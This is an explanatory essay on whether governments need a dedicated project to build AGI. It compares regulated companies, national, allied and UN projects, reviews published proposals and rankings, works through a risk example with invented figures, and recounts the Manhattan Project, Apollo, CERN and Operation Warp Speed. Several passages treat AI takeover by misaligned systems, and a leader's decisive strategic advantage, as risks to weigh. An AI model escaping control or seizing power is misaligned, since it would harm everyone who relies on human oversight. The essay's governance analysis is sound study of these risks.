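# When would a dedicated project to develop advanced AI be needed, and what would it involve?

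## What is a dedicated AI project, and what are the alternatives?

A dedicated AI project is an organisation that one or more governments set up or direct to develop the most advanced AI. Private companies do this work today, while governments mostly fund, buy, test or regulate what the companies make. Since 2023, some researchers, company heads and politicians have proposed that one or more states build the most capable systems instead. Some supporters expect development to cost more than private investors can afford. Others fear that rival developers will neglect safety to stay ahead, or that foreign spies will steal the results. Opponents doubt that a government would do better, and worry about what one organisation could do with so much power.

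Most of the proposals aim at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can do. Exact definitions vary. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, defines AGI as AI that equals or exceeds human ability across all cognitive domains, according to the news site MeriTalk. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a Forethought research note with a draft treaty attached, defines it as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task. The definition of AGI matters more once it is part of a law. Under Forethought's draft treaty, permanent rules must replace the interim ones within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes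 first, and an expert committee may have to rule on whether AGI has arrived.

### How companies build frontier models

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Only a few companies can build one, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Training starts with pre-training, usually the largest stage, in which the model learns from vast amounts of data. The model predicts the next piece of a text, and software compares the prediction with the actual text and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make later predictions slightly better. Repeating this step many times takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips in large data centres. The company then trains the model further to follow instructions, work through long problems and refuse some requests.

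The numbers that remain at the end of training are the model weights. Anyone who copies them and has enough chips can run the model without repeating the training, so a thief gets most of what the developer paid for. Many companies therefore keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model over the internet, though some developers publish theirs.

Governments can track chips much more easily than weights, because chips are expensive, fill whole buildings and come from few suppliers. President Biden's 2023 executive order relied on this. It required companies to notify the government before training a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and to share the results of their safety tests (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). The order didn't specify which tests to run, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Later that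 year, Hastings-Woodhouse still described frontier development as private work under very little government oversight. The government has since become slightly more involved. An executive order that Trump signed in June 2026 directs the National Security Agency to define a classified threshold for models' cyber capabilities and share it with developers, according to *A CERN for AI is a distraction*.

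Much of the argument about projects concerns the lead, the time by which one developer or country is ahead of the next in capability. A developer with a long lead has time to stop and check its work. Automated AI research, in which AI systems build better AI systems, could make a lead much more valuable, since progress might then become much faster and a lead of a few months might mean a large difference in capability. Forethought's note gives this as a main reason for wanting a single developer, which could slow down or pause for a few months at the most dangerous point.

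### What separates a project from a regulator

A dedicated project builds AI models. A regulator writes and enforces rules for those who build them, as the European Union's AI Office does under the AI Act. A testing institute examines models and reports what they can do. The US AI Safety Institute did this until the government "dismantled and repurposed" it in less than two years, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026). An inspectorate checks whether countries or companies keep their commitments. The usual example is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which issues nuclear safety standards, supports inspections and helps coordinate the response to nuclear emergencies. National laws make its standards binding.

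People who advocate one of these bodies often advocate another as well. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every other company agreed to one. Hassabis said he thought so, and that he had long hoped developers would collaborate scientifically as AGI came near, in an international equivalent of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory (reprinted in *Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026). Six months later he published a plan for a US-led watchdog that could screen the most advanced models and coordinate an industry-wide slowdown (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). The CERN idea points towards a shared project, whereas the watchdog plan leaves development with the companies.

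The two can also work side by side. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) describes a monitoring body that checks how countries use their computing power. Only countries that accept verifiable limits may import large numbers of chips. A separate international facility carries out all frontier training, and the monitoring body supervises the transfer of models out of it.

That last plan includes centralisation, meaning that only one project in a country or bloc may pre-train frontier models. A government could also run a project without centralisation, by opening its own laboratory and letting the companies carry on. Nationalisation, in which a government takes ownership of an AI company or its assets, is not required either. Forethought's plan would contract the development out to one or more existing companies. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the US government might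 reach a similar result through the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct scarce supplies to national defence. If the project took up all the computing power this way, nobody else could train a frontier model. Whether the Act allows this is legally disputed. A more limited alternative to a project is soft nationalisation, in which the state takes increasing control of companies that stay privately owned, through reporting duties, release rules, contracts or equity stakes.

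### "CERN for AI" and "Manhattan Project for AI"

Public debate seldom uses these terms. It mostly uses two historical labels, which are poor guides to what a speaker wants. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus first publicly proposed a "CERN for AI" at a summit in Geneva in 2017, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP). *CERN for AI*, by the European research confederation CLAIRE, traces the confederation's own use of the phrase to 2018. The Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, later catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that had used the label. It found four meanings: a publicly funded counterweight to commercial laboratories, an international institute that tests models, a way to keep Europe competitive in computing power, and a joint project to build frontier models. This summary of the catalogue comes from a reply published with *A CERN for AI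 is a distraction*. The reply was written with the help of Anthropic's model Claude, so the exact wording of the categories should be treated with some caution. The range of meanings is easy to confirm from the proposals themselves, and is clearest when they are sorted by what the institution would do day to day.

Some proposed projects would build frontier models. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, proposes merging the existing frontier efforts into a single project that is highly secure, safe and transparent. Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* sets out a plan for a European institute that would build its own trustworthy models, at a cost of €30–35 billion over three years. Brundage's plan would reduce the number of frontier developers to one, whereas the European plan would add another. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* criticizes the second kind of proposal,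 arguing that a new laboratory would stay two or three generations behind unless everyone else paused.

Others want safety research but no new frontier model. Marcus, in *A CERN for AI and the Global Governance*, still favoured a CERN in October 2023, but one for AI safety. Frazier, in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, calls for an international body modelled on CERN to study the risks of AI. The testing institute in the Simon Institute's list would instead examine models that others had built.

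The use with the most money behind it concerns computing power. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced an investment programme called InvestAI and said Europe wanted to repeat CERN's success. Swissinfo reported that the EU had earmarked €200 billion for AI "gigafactories", which are very large data centres. Research Professional News' *Cern for AI seen as a positive step* (2025) is more careful, reporting €20 billion of EU funding within a total of €200 billion from the EU, industry and other sources. A project needs data centres, but somebody also has to decide who trains what in them. Max Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations welcomed the sum but asked of the new facilities, "How are they going to be run?" Science Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* is blunter, and contrasts the programme with the binding treaty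 through which twelve countries pooled their resources to create CERN.

A fifth use refers to giving scientists access to AI for their own research. The European Commission's scientific advisers proposed a "CERN for AI in Science" in March 2024 (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *Towards a European large scale initiative on artificial intelligence*). The mathematician Dimitris Koukoulopoulos used a similar phrase in *A CERN for AI-assisted science?* in September 2026, after OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. He wants the scientific community to organise its own institutional response.

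The term "Manhattan Project for AI", after the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, is hardly more precise, as Brundage also remarks. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner used it to mean a government-led effort to build superintelligence. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* calls Stargate a step in that direction, although Stargate is a private programme of data centres. The executive order behind the US government's Genesis Mission also invoked the Manhattan Project, but Fermilab's *Collaborative project opportunities in the Genesis Mission* describes the mission as using AI to speed up scientific discovery. Of these three, only the effort Aschenbrenner described is a dedicated project to build frontier AI.

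### From research papers to Congress, 2023–2024

People began to discuss the idea seriously in 2023, after ChatGPT showed how fast AI was progressing. One of the most ambitious plans that year was MAGIC, the Multinational AGI Consortium. *We can prevent AI disaster like we prevented nuclear* describes a single international facility that would do all high-risk AI research and release a breakthrough only after proving it safe. Everywhere else, a global moratorium would forbid training above a set amount of computing power. Supporters expected that the facility could be cautious because it would have no competitors. That July, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) considered the wider question of which international bodies advanced AI might need. The team's affiliations included Google DeepMind and OpenAI, two of the companies that such bodies would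 affect most.

Politicians soon began using this language. *AI-Relevant Regulation* notes that the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, proposed an international AI body modelled on CERN, and that a petition for a CERN-like AI facility in Europe drew some support. Criticism came about as quickly, and by 21 June 2023 the *Financial Times* had printed a letter dismissing the talk as "just rhetoric".

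In June 2024 Aschenbrenner recast the idea as a national and military project in a long essay, *Situational Awareness*, which has a chapter titled "The Project". Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) summarised his argument that AI companies guard their research so badly that key breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, and that superintelligence will become the United States' most important defence project. Aschenbrenner was making a forecast as well as a recommendation, so his claims can be checked against events. Dubach did this in May 2026 in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* and found that most of the technological predictions were holding up while most of the political ones were not. The laboratories had not merged, Congress had not approved trillions of dollars, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act for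 a project. Dubach calls the political verdict provisional, since some of the deadlines run to 2027–28 or to the end of the decade.

On 19 November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and ..." AGI. This non-binding recommendation was the first of 32 in its annual report. The Commission stressed partnership with private companies but did not specify how the money should be invested, so the programme could have been anything from a state laboratory to a large set of contracts. Two commissioners were still explaining the plan in February 2025, in Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). A year before the report, supporters of MAGIC had wanted a single project as a way to end the kind of race that the Commission now wanted to win.

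### The four arrangements

Whether a project is a good idea depends on what would happen without it, so Forethought's note compares a project of allied democracies with three alternatives. The table shows all four arrangements. A national project is under one government, and a multinational project is sponsored and overseen by several.

| Arrangement | Who builds frontier models | Who has the last word |
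|---|---|---|
| Regulated private companies | Several competing companies | Each company, within limits set by governments |
| National project | One organisation, or its contractors | One government |
| Multinational project of allied states | One organisation, or its contractors | The member states, by vote |
| Global project under the UN | One organisation open to all countries | The UN's member states |

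Forethought compares an allied project with several alternatives. An allied project could reduce racing by creating a monopoly, and governments could make it more secure than regulated companies would be, but it would concentrate power more and probably produce less innovation. Compared with a purely American project, it would have more legitimacy, the allies would restrain one another, and they might gain a longer lead by pooling their resources. But it would also involve more bureaucracy and give more people access to secrets. A UN project would be more legitimate than an allied one and more likely to include China, but it would be harder to set up, would require more concessions to authoritarian governments and could stall in the Security Council. Forethought tentatively favors the allied project, and is least sure that this is better than well-regulated private development.

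Real proposals do not always fit one row. Under Forethought's plan, the United States would hold 52% of the votes and most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the multinational project would operate day to day much like a national one. The *Global Public Benefit AI Lab*, a campaigner's design for a worldwide laboratory, would be accountable to citizens as well as to member states. Its initial endowment would be $15 billion or more, around half of what the Centre for Future Generations budgets for three years of a European institute.

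A country can also move from one arrangement to another. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats national regulation, an inspectorate and a public-private partnership of US allies as separate institutions. It sets out five phases for the partnership: an agreement on a pilot, the pilot itself, investment that grows if the pilot goes well, absorption of the remaining projects, and agreements with adversaries. Forethought's note expects a more abrupt start, in which some event changes the political mood and leaders adopt whatever plan is ready. A government that did not want to decide in that mood could choose a trigger in advance, meaning an event or measured result that would start or reopen the decision to create a project.

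## How can one tell whether a project is needed?

People who say that the world needs a dedicated AI project may mean that the project is desirable, required, or inevitable. It is desirable if it would turn out better than the alternatives, required if no feasible alternative is good enough, and inevitable if governments will create one whatever anyone advises. People often switch between these claims, although each needs different evidence.

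A project would be desirable but not required if well-regulated companies would keep the dangers at a level most people could accept and the project would reduce them slightly further. A project would be inevitable but not desirable if a frightened government were bound to set up a badly run one after some disaster. A required project is always desirable, because a project is required only if it would be good enough and every alternative would not.

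Forethought tentatively prefers an allied project, which leaves open whether the world could manage without one. Aschenbrenner's prediction that the US government would take over the work was about what is inevitable rather than what is needed. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) argues that lightly regulated companies and a US national project are both unacceptably dangerous, and that governments should build the means to halt frontier development altogether. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects uncontrolled superintelligence to end in human extinction. If they are right, the danger of leaving development to companies doesn't show that a national project is needed, because the project would be unacceptably dangerous too.

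### Is a project coming anyway?

An appendix to *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, Forethought, 2024) gives three arguments that centralising Western AGI development is inevitable and replies to each.

One argument, based on economies of scale, is that if training runs keep getting more expensive, fewer and fewer developers will be able to pay for them, until only one is left. Hadshar and Davidson agree that rising costs tend to reduce the number of projects, but not that they reduce it to one. If revenue from AGI is more than double the cost of training it, two developers can split the revenue and both still make money. More generally, if *n* developers share a total revenue *R* equally and each pays a cost *C*, all of them can survive as long as *R*/*n* is greater than *C*. This somewhat overstates how many can survive, because competition also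 lowers prices and so reduces *R*. A single project might still be cheaper for society because it would pay for training only once, but markets don't always produce the cheapest arrangement. Competition may also produce enough innovation to justify the duplicated cost, and antitrust law works against monopolies.

Another argument is that the leader will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate the world. Automated AI research might let a small lead grow until nobody else could catch up. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* takes seriously the possibility that the first project to build AGI would become a world government in practice, though it also describes a future in which bottlenecks slow progress and competitors soon catch up. An online post, *My rough ranking of different ways superintelligence could be developed*, describes centralisation as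 very likely without coordination, whoever builds superintelligence. It leaves open whether power would end up with a company, the United States and its allies, or a broader coalition.

Even if this is correct, the monopoly could belong to a private company rather than a dedicated project. Hadshar and Davidson also think governments could prevent the monopoly. Governments could appoint outside overseers to monitor how the leader trains and uses its models. They could also require the leader to offer cheap access to models close to its best, and to sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power. Hadshar and Davidson believe that such measures, if implemented well, could make a decisive advantage very unlikely. But a government would have to impose them on a company that might soon be more capable than the government, so the rules would need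 to be in force early. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expects any system that relies entirely on ordinary regulation to fall behind if AI passes rapidly through the human range of ability.

The remaining argument is that AGI would matter so much to military power that no government would leave it in private hands. Hadshar and Davidson accept that the US government will want to be heavily involved, but it could be involved through defence contracts and public-private partnerships. It already buys most of its advanced weapons this way. Bostrom points out that private companies such as Lockheed Martin make these weapons, and that the government, as their main customer and regulator, controls the companies closely without owning them.

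Events in 2026 mostly support this reply. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes a gradual increase in US control over companies that remain private, and expects outright nationalisation only if milder measures fail or a crisis occurs. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) adds that a government has reason to want several developers, because it has no leverage over its only capable supplier. That year Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and a customer with other suppliers is better placed in such a dispute. Having other suppliers matters less if the state owns the laboratory, because the state could give it orders.

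None of this rules out a project. Hadshar and Davidson call centralisation plausible, say they may be wrong about whether it is inevitable, and admit that they are not very close to the US government. They also agree that if a single project were certain to come, it would be better to start working towards a good version early, though that would not show that the world needs one.

### A test for "required"

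To show that a project is required, a supporter has to do five things:

1. Name the harm that the project would prevent, and say how much risk of it is tolerable.
2. Show that regulated companies cannot bring the risk down to that level.
3. Show that a project can.
4. Count the harms that the project would add.
5. Show that a good version of the project can be reached, and not only an ideal one.

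The harm has to be specific, because different harms need different remedies. Barnett and Scher list four: people lose control of AI, malicious or careless people misuse it, great powers go to war over it, or the world becomes stuck with bad values or a lasting dictatorship. "Falling behind China" does not belong on the list until somebody explains what harm would follow from it. If the feared result is a Chinese dictatorship over the world, an American dictatorship is also relevant. The tolerable level is a value judgement, and it is better to decide it before looking at the options, because people may otherwise be tempted to set the level so that their favourite option passes.

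A state project should be compared with companies under the best regulation that a government could realistically achieve, rather than under today's weak rules. In September 2026 six leading AI and chip companies signed an accord with the White House on superintelligence, but as *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) notes, it sets no penalties and doesn't address how fast the companies develop AI. Current policy is therefore inadequate for slowing a race, but stricter rules might work. A project also isn't needed just because it would do better than the companies, since they might do well enough. If the harm is theft of model weights, for example, the companies fail only if their security would remain below the level needed, even with government help.

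Supporters often give too little attention to whether the project would work. A new laboratory does not end a race if the existing companies carry on. Bostrom objects that a "CERN for AGI" would leave companies and powerful countries with the same incentives to run their own efforts, and he doubts that it could currently be large enough to gain a commanding lead. For the project to reduce racing, governments would have to ban other developers from continuing, so supporters also have to show that such a ban is achievable. Forethought's international plan includes one for its members.

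A project would also create dangers. Hadshar and Davidson worry most about abuse of power, because a single project would have no competitors with the expertise and motive to expose it, and would be closer to the government than several companies would be. A project might also lead China to speed up its own AI development and try harder to steal the model weights. A supporter who leaves out these dangers has shown at most that the project would reduce one risk.

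Finally, a good version has to be achievable. Bostrom says the relevant comparison is with models that have some realistic prospect of being implemented, not with an idealised world order. The same standard applies to regulation, which can also look good on paper. Hadshar and Davidson have not seen plans for a single project that come close to being robust enough, and ask what would stop it from ignoring its checks and balances once it had huge amounts of power. They also observe that good projects and good regulation probably go together, since both depend on the US government doing its job well. This weakens the argument that the government should build AGI itself because it is too incompetent to regulate AI companies.

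### Belfield's seven criteria

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, made one of the few explicit comparisons of possible developers in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. He chose seven desirable properties and ranked private companies, a national project and a US-led project of allies on each. In the table, 1 is best and 3 is worst.

| Property | What it means | Companies | National | Allied |
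|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | People widely accept the process as fair, and it spreads the benefits broadly | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure | Security is strong enough to keep the AI from people who may misuse it | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | Nobody deploys the AI before rigorous tests show that it will not cause a catastrophe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Non-adversarial | No harmful race leads developers to take shortcuts | 2 | 3 | 1 |
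| Peaceful | The risk of instability or violent conflict is not excessive | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Not prone to misuse | Whoever deploys the AI is unlikely to use it to control people or weaken democracy | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | It has a real chance of happening | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Belfield gives reasons for the ranking but no measurements. He thinks companies have weak security, strong incentives to hurry, and do not bear all of the harm they may cause. A national project could impose strict security, but other states might feel threatened and respond with a race or with force. An allied project would include several decision-makers and could reassure adversaries more easily, but it would be harder to set up. He says researchers do not agree on which developer would do best, and he wants to contribute to the debate rather than resolve it.

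Adding up the ranks is also misleading, because the total treats feasibility as just another desirable property, and an allied project that never comes into being has none of the other six. The totals put the allied project far ahead, with 10 against 16 each for companies and a national project (lower is better). Without the allied project, companies beat a national project on four properties and lose on three. Nor can ranks show that a project is required, because the developer in last place may still be good enough and the one in first place may not be.

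Barnett and Scher give a US national project a high risk of losing control, of war and of lasting bad government, but a low risk of misuse. They rate the risks of light-touch regulation as high for loss of control and misuse, and middling for the other two. Belfield ranks a national project worst on misuse, but Belfield means misuse by whoever deploys the AI, including the government, while Barnett and Scher mean misuse by people such as terrorists. In both assessments, a national project is worse than companies on war and abuse of state power.

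Belfield and Bostrom disagree about legitimacy. Belfield ranks a national project above companies, whereas Bostrom prefers companies that people and governments all over the world can invest in. Bostrom compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same share, to nearly 1, when one person has everything. Global share ownership scores roughly 0.90 to 0.92. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score about 0.96, because it would exclude 95.8% of the world's people. This is a reason to doubt that public ownership must be fairer, but the calculation covers only the distribution of shares, not whether people would accept decisions by shareholders as readily as decisions by an elected government.

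Other comparisons depend just as much on judgement. Algon (2025), in *Open Global Investment*, compares several models of governance in a table and acknowledges that the compilers filled in many of the cells themselves. The table gives today's companies and a project modelled on Intelsat, a satellite consortium in which countries voted by investment, the same middling score for concentrating power. Belfield, by contrast, thinks a shared project is the least open to abuse. Martin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, find that the best strategy depends on how hard it is to make AI pursue the intended goals and how soon advanced AI arrives. Cooperation does best when the problem is easier and there is more time, while a moratorium may be necessary if the problem is very hard. Two people who agree about every institution could therefore still rank them differently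 because they disagree about these assumptions.

### A worked example with invented numbers

An example with invented figures makes the test more concrete. Suppose that three harms matter: AI takes over, somebody steals a model and causes a catastrophe with it, or a small group seizes power permanently. Suppose also that these harms are equally bad and that at most one can happen, so we can add their chances.

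| Arrangement | AI takeover | Catastrophe after theft | Permanent seizure of power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies as regulated today | 8% | 3% | 2% | 13% |
| Poor project | 6% | 2% | 6% | 14% |
| Good project | 6% | 2% | 3% | 11% |
| Good regulation | 7% | 2% | 2% | 11% |

If people will tolerate a total risk of 12%, the current arrangement is not good enough. A good project and good regulation would each be good enough, so the project is needed only if good regulation is out of reach. If the only achievable project is a poor one, creating it makes matters worse, although it lowers the risks of takeover and theft. If people will tolerate only 10%, none of the four options is good enough, which leaves a halt or some better design.

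Nobody knows in advance whether a project will be good. If the chance that it will be is *p*, the expected risk is 14 − 3*p* per cent, which is within the 12 per cent limit only if *p* is at least two-thirds. If an attempt at regulation has a chance *q* of succeeding and otherwise leaves things as they are, its expected risk is 13 − 2*q* per cent, which is within the limit only if *q* is at least one-half. If the same government is equally likely to succeed at either task, regulation has the lower expected risk unless success is certain, in which case the risks are equal. This assumes that failed regulation does no harm. Rules that took time and staff away from safety work would raise its expected risk.

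The comparison depends heavily on the assumption that all harms are equally bad. Suppose one counts an AI takeover as twice as bad as the others, perhaps because a human dictatorship might one day end and extinction would not. The weighted totals become 21 for companies today, 20 for a poor project, 17 for a good project and 18 for good regulation. The good project is now better than good regulation, and even the poor project is slightly better than the present arrangement. Giving more weight to a dictatorship would move the totals the other way. The assumption that only one harm can happen matters much less. If the harms were independent, the chance of at least one would be about half a percentage point lower in each row.

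Somebody would have to estimate real figures to use the method in practice. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a centralised project have a team, separate from the people who manage the risks, to estimate the probability of catastrophe at each stage of development. That team would not exist until the project did, so a government deciding whether to create the project would first need similar estimates for the companies.

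### Does quality matter more than the number of projects?

Hadshar and Davidson conclude that it is very unclear whether centralising Western development would be good or bad. Their best guess is that it would be bad overall because it would concentrate power. They doubt the benefits would make up for this, since China would probably speed up in response, and the US government could regulate several companies and help protect them from theft.

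They list specific ways they could be wrong. Perhaps only a single project could be made secure enough, or regulation would fail to control racing between Western companies. Perhaps China would not speed up much, or somebody will find a robust way to limit a project's power. A good project might also be easier to achieve than good regulation. They put the chance of disaster from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend) below 10%, but acknowledge that many people put it higher. As the worked example shows, greater concern about takeover can be enough to reverse the conclusion.

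Given this uncertainty, Hadshar and Davidson recommend working on good versions of both arrangements instead of promoting either. They believe the difference between a good and a bad project, or between good and bad regulation, is much larger than the difference between one project and several. The invented figures are consistent with this but can't confirm it. In them, the good and poor projects differ by three percentage points, and the good project and good regulation don't differ.

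One way to test the claim is to look for a risk that grows with the number of projects. Suppose each project has an independent chance *p* of causing a catastrophe that the others cannot stop. With *n* projects, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 5%, the chance is 5% with one project and about 23% with five. But if good regulation reduced the risk of each project to 1%, five projects would carry a total risk of 4.9%, about the same as one careless project. At low levels of risk, the total is roughly *n* times *p*. Quality therefore matters more than number only if care can change the risk per project by a larger factor than centralisation changes the number of projects, which is a factor of five when five companies are replaced by one project.

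The formula probably overstates the effect of the number of projects. Companies use similar methods, so their failures would not be independent, and one might discover a safety technique that the others could copy. But the formula also leaves out competition, which could make each project less careful. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models this as a game between laboratories that divide their computing power between research and other uses. As more laboratories join, each may put a smaller share into research, but the total risk still rises in the cases the paper calibrates. In the model, if all the laboratories published their capability findings at once, they would slow to the pace of a coordinated group, even with the same number of laboratories. The size of these effects is uncertain because the model is fitted to an assumption that racing laboratories put half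 of their computing power into research, and it leaves out losses to people with no stake in the laboratories.

Hadshar and Davidson's claim is plausible but too general. It is strongest for abuse of power, where the rules that bind a project make a large difference, and weakest for a danger that any single developer could cause and nobody else could contain. Their own suggestions also make the number of projects less important than it first appears. One is a single project that may only pre-train and safety-test models, and must share models close to the frontier with several companies that adapt and sell them. Another is to have several developers, each of which needs a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable model. In both cases one authority controls the most dangerous step while several companies compete for customers. The single project does not depend on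 companies complying when the authority refuses approval, but it leaves the authority holding the most capable models.

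## When have governments set up dedicated projects before?

Supporters of a dedicated AI project usually cite the Manhattan Project, Apollo, CERN or Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines. The four differ in who controlled the work and how much of it the state did itself, and only some of the reasons for creating them apply to AI. The Baruch Plan of 1946, which never got past negotiation, is the closest governments have come to giving one world body a monopoly on a dangerous technology.

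### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project aimed to build an atomic bomb, if possible before Germany did. President Roosevelt set up a small uranium committee in October 1939, after Albert Einstein warned him that such bombs were conceivable, and scientists ran the work for almost three years. In *The Manhattan Project*, an official history, Gosling (2010) finds that no single decision created the project. Roosevelt approved full-scale plants in December 1942, but a series of smaller commitments had already made that decision almost inevitable.

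The Army took over the American atomic bomb project in 1942 because it could enforce secrecy and its Corps of Engineers knew how to build very large plants. General Leslie Groves, who had managed the Pentagon's construction, took command that September. A committee with one member each from the Army, the Navy and the civilian research office oversaw the work.

No company would have taken on the Manhattan Project alone. An atomic bomb needs either a rare form of uranium or the artificial element plutonium, and in 1942 nobody knew how to make enough of either. The scientists had four possible methods and could not tell which was best, so they recommended developing all four. In November the project's leaders dropped one and decided to build full-scale plants for the other three, before anyone had shown that those methods would work. Only a customer that cared far more about time than money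 would pay for this. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* gives a final cost of $2.2 billion, compared with an original estimate of about $148 million, which covered a shorter period.

Private firms nevertheless did most of the building. DuPont, which built the plutonium works, had told Groves that the chances of mass-producing plutonium by 1945 were low. The company had been accused of profiteering in the First World War, so it charged its costs plus one dollar, gave the government its patents and promised to leave the bomb business afterwards. Scientists at the Chicago laboratory that had produced the first chain reaction complained that they were becoming a subsidiary of DuPont.

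Secrecy let Groves make decisions with little regard for ordinary politics. Many workers learned what they had been making only when they heard about Hiroshima on the radio. The Secretary of War discouraged members of Congress from asking questions, and in early 1944 congressional leaders agreed to fund the project without knowing what it was. The secrecy was less effective against the Soviet Union. According to Gosling, Soviet intelligence had been receiving reports from its agents since the summer of 1942.

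The project clearly succeeded on 16 July 1945, when the Trinity test in the New Mexico desert produced an explosion equivalent to about 18,600 tons of TNT. By then the original reason for the project had gone, because Germany had surrendered in May. German scientists had in fact made very little progress towards a bomb. The work continued with Japan as the target. In June a group of Chicago scientists had urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place first, but the committee advising the president decided against it.

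### Apollo

NASA had planned a Moon landing under President Eisenhower, who did not want one. Lambright's *Managing America to the Moon* attributes the shift to presidential support in 1961 to Soviet successes in space and the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, which left President Kennedy looking for a bold response. That May, he set the goal of landing a man on the Moon and bringing him home safely before the end of the decade. No company would have done this by itself, because the government was the only customer.

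NASA, a civilian agency, kept control of Apollo's design and contracted out most of the work. Its administrator, James Webb, often said that 90 to 95% of the work was done outside government. Boeing, North American and Douglas each built one stage of the rocket. By the mid-1960s, contractors had about 377,000 people on the programme, while NASA employed about 36,000, according to American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*. Webb also kept NASA's engineering centres strong so that its staff could deal confidently with industry. A government that hired AI companies to build its models would need similar in-house expertise to know whether it was getting what it had paid for.

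Webb knew that Apollo would need political support for years after the first excitement, and he used contracts and building sites to get it. NASA put its new spacecraft centre near Houston, the home of the congressman who chaired the subcommittee responsible for its budget. In 1963 Kennedy suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union might cooperate in space. Nothing came of the idea, but it encouraged critics in Congress who wanted to cut NASA's budget, and the agency got a much smaller increase than it had asked for. A government that launched a national AI project as a race and later tried to make it international would probably face similar trouble.

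The Moon landing in July 1969 showed that NASA had met the goal. The Congressional Research Service puts the programme's cost at $19.4 billion, with annual spending peaking at about 0.4% of GDP.

### CERN

European governments founded CERN in 1954 to help rebuild science after the war. Its remit, quoted in Wright's student project on whether the CERN model would suit AI, is "nuclear research of a pure scientific and fundamental character". Universities already employed physicists, but the largest particle accelerators cost more than any one country could afford, and they produced nothing that companies could sell.

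CERN's member states control it through a council, according to the British think tank Chatham House. Each state sends two delegates, one for its government and one for its scientists, but has only one vote, and the council decides by simple majority. CERN supplies the machines, and people employed elsewhere do much of the scientific work. More than 10,000 scientists and engineers from hundreds of universities and laboratories helped design and build the Large Hadron Collider, its biggest accelerator. CERN has no planned end point, and people judge it by discoveries such as the Higgs boson.

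An open laboratory like CERN is a poor model for a project meant to stay ahead of its rivals, since the rivals could read the results. It would suit research that is safe to share, such as ways to test models. Even then the comparison is imperfect, because CERN owns the instruments its scientists need, whereas an AI safety laboratory that trained no frontier models would depend on companies for access to theirs, as Chatham House points out.

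### Operation Warp Speed

Operation Warp Speed, which began in 2020, barely counts as a dedicated project, because private companies developed the vaccines. They already knew how to make vaccines and had customers for them. But a company normally waits for trial results before building the capacity to make millions of doses, in case the vaccine fails. The US government took over much of this risk by helping to pay for trials and manufacturing, and by ordering doses in advance.

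The economist Sebastien Laye, in the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025), credits Operation Warp Speed with producing RNA vaccines within a year. This slightly overstates the programme's role, because Pfizer accepted an advance order but no government money for development. Success was easy to recognise because the Food and Drug Administration, which made none of the vaccines, had said in advance that a vaccine should be at least 50% effective.

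Laye wants the government to play a similar part in AI. It would set definitions and tests, coordinate computing power, protect the companies from spies and fund a few ambitious research projects. He is certain that within a year this would produce an AI system able to automate AI research, but he gives no evidence for that timeline. He also doesn't discuss a limit of this approach. A government can order a vaccine in advance because it can specify exactly what it wants to buy, which is much harder with safe AGI.

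### The Baruch Plan

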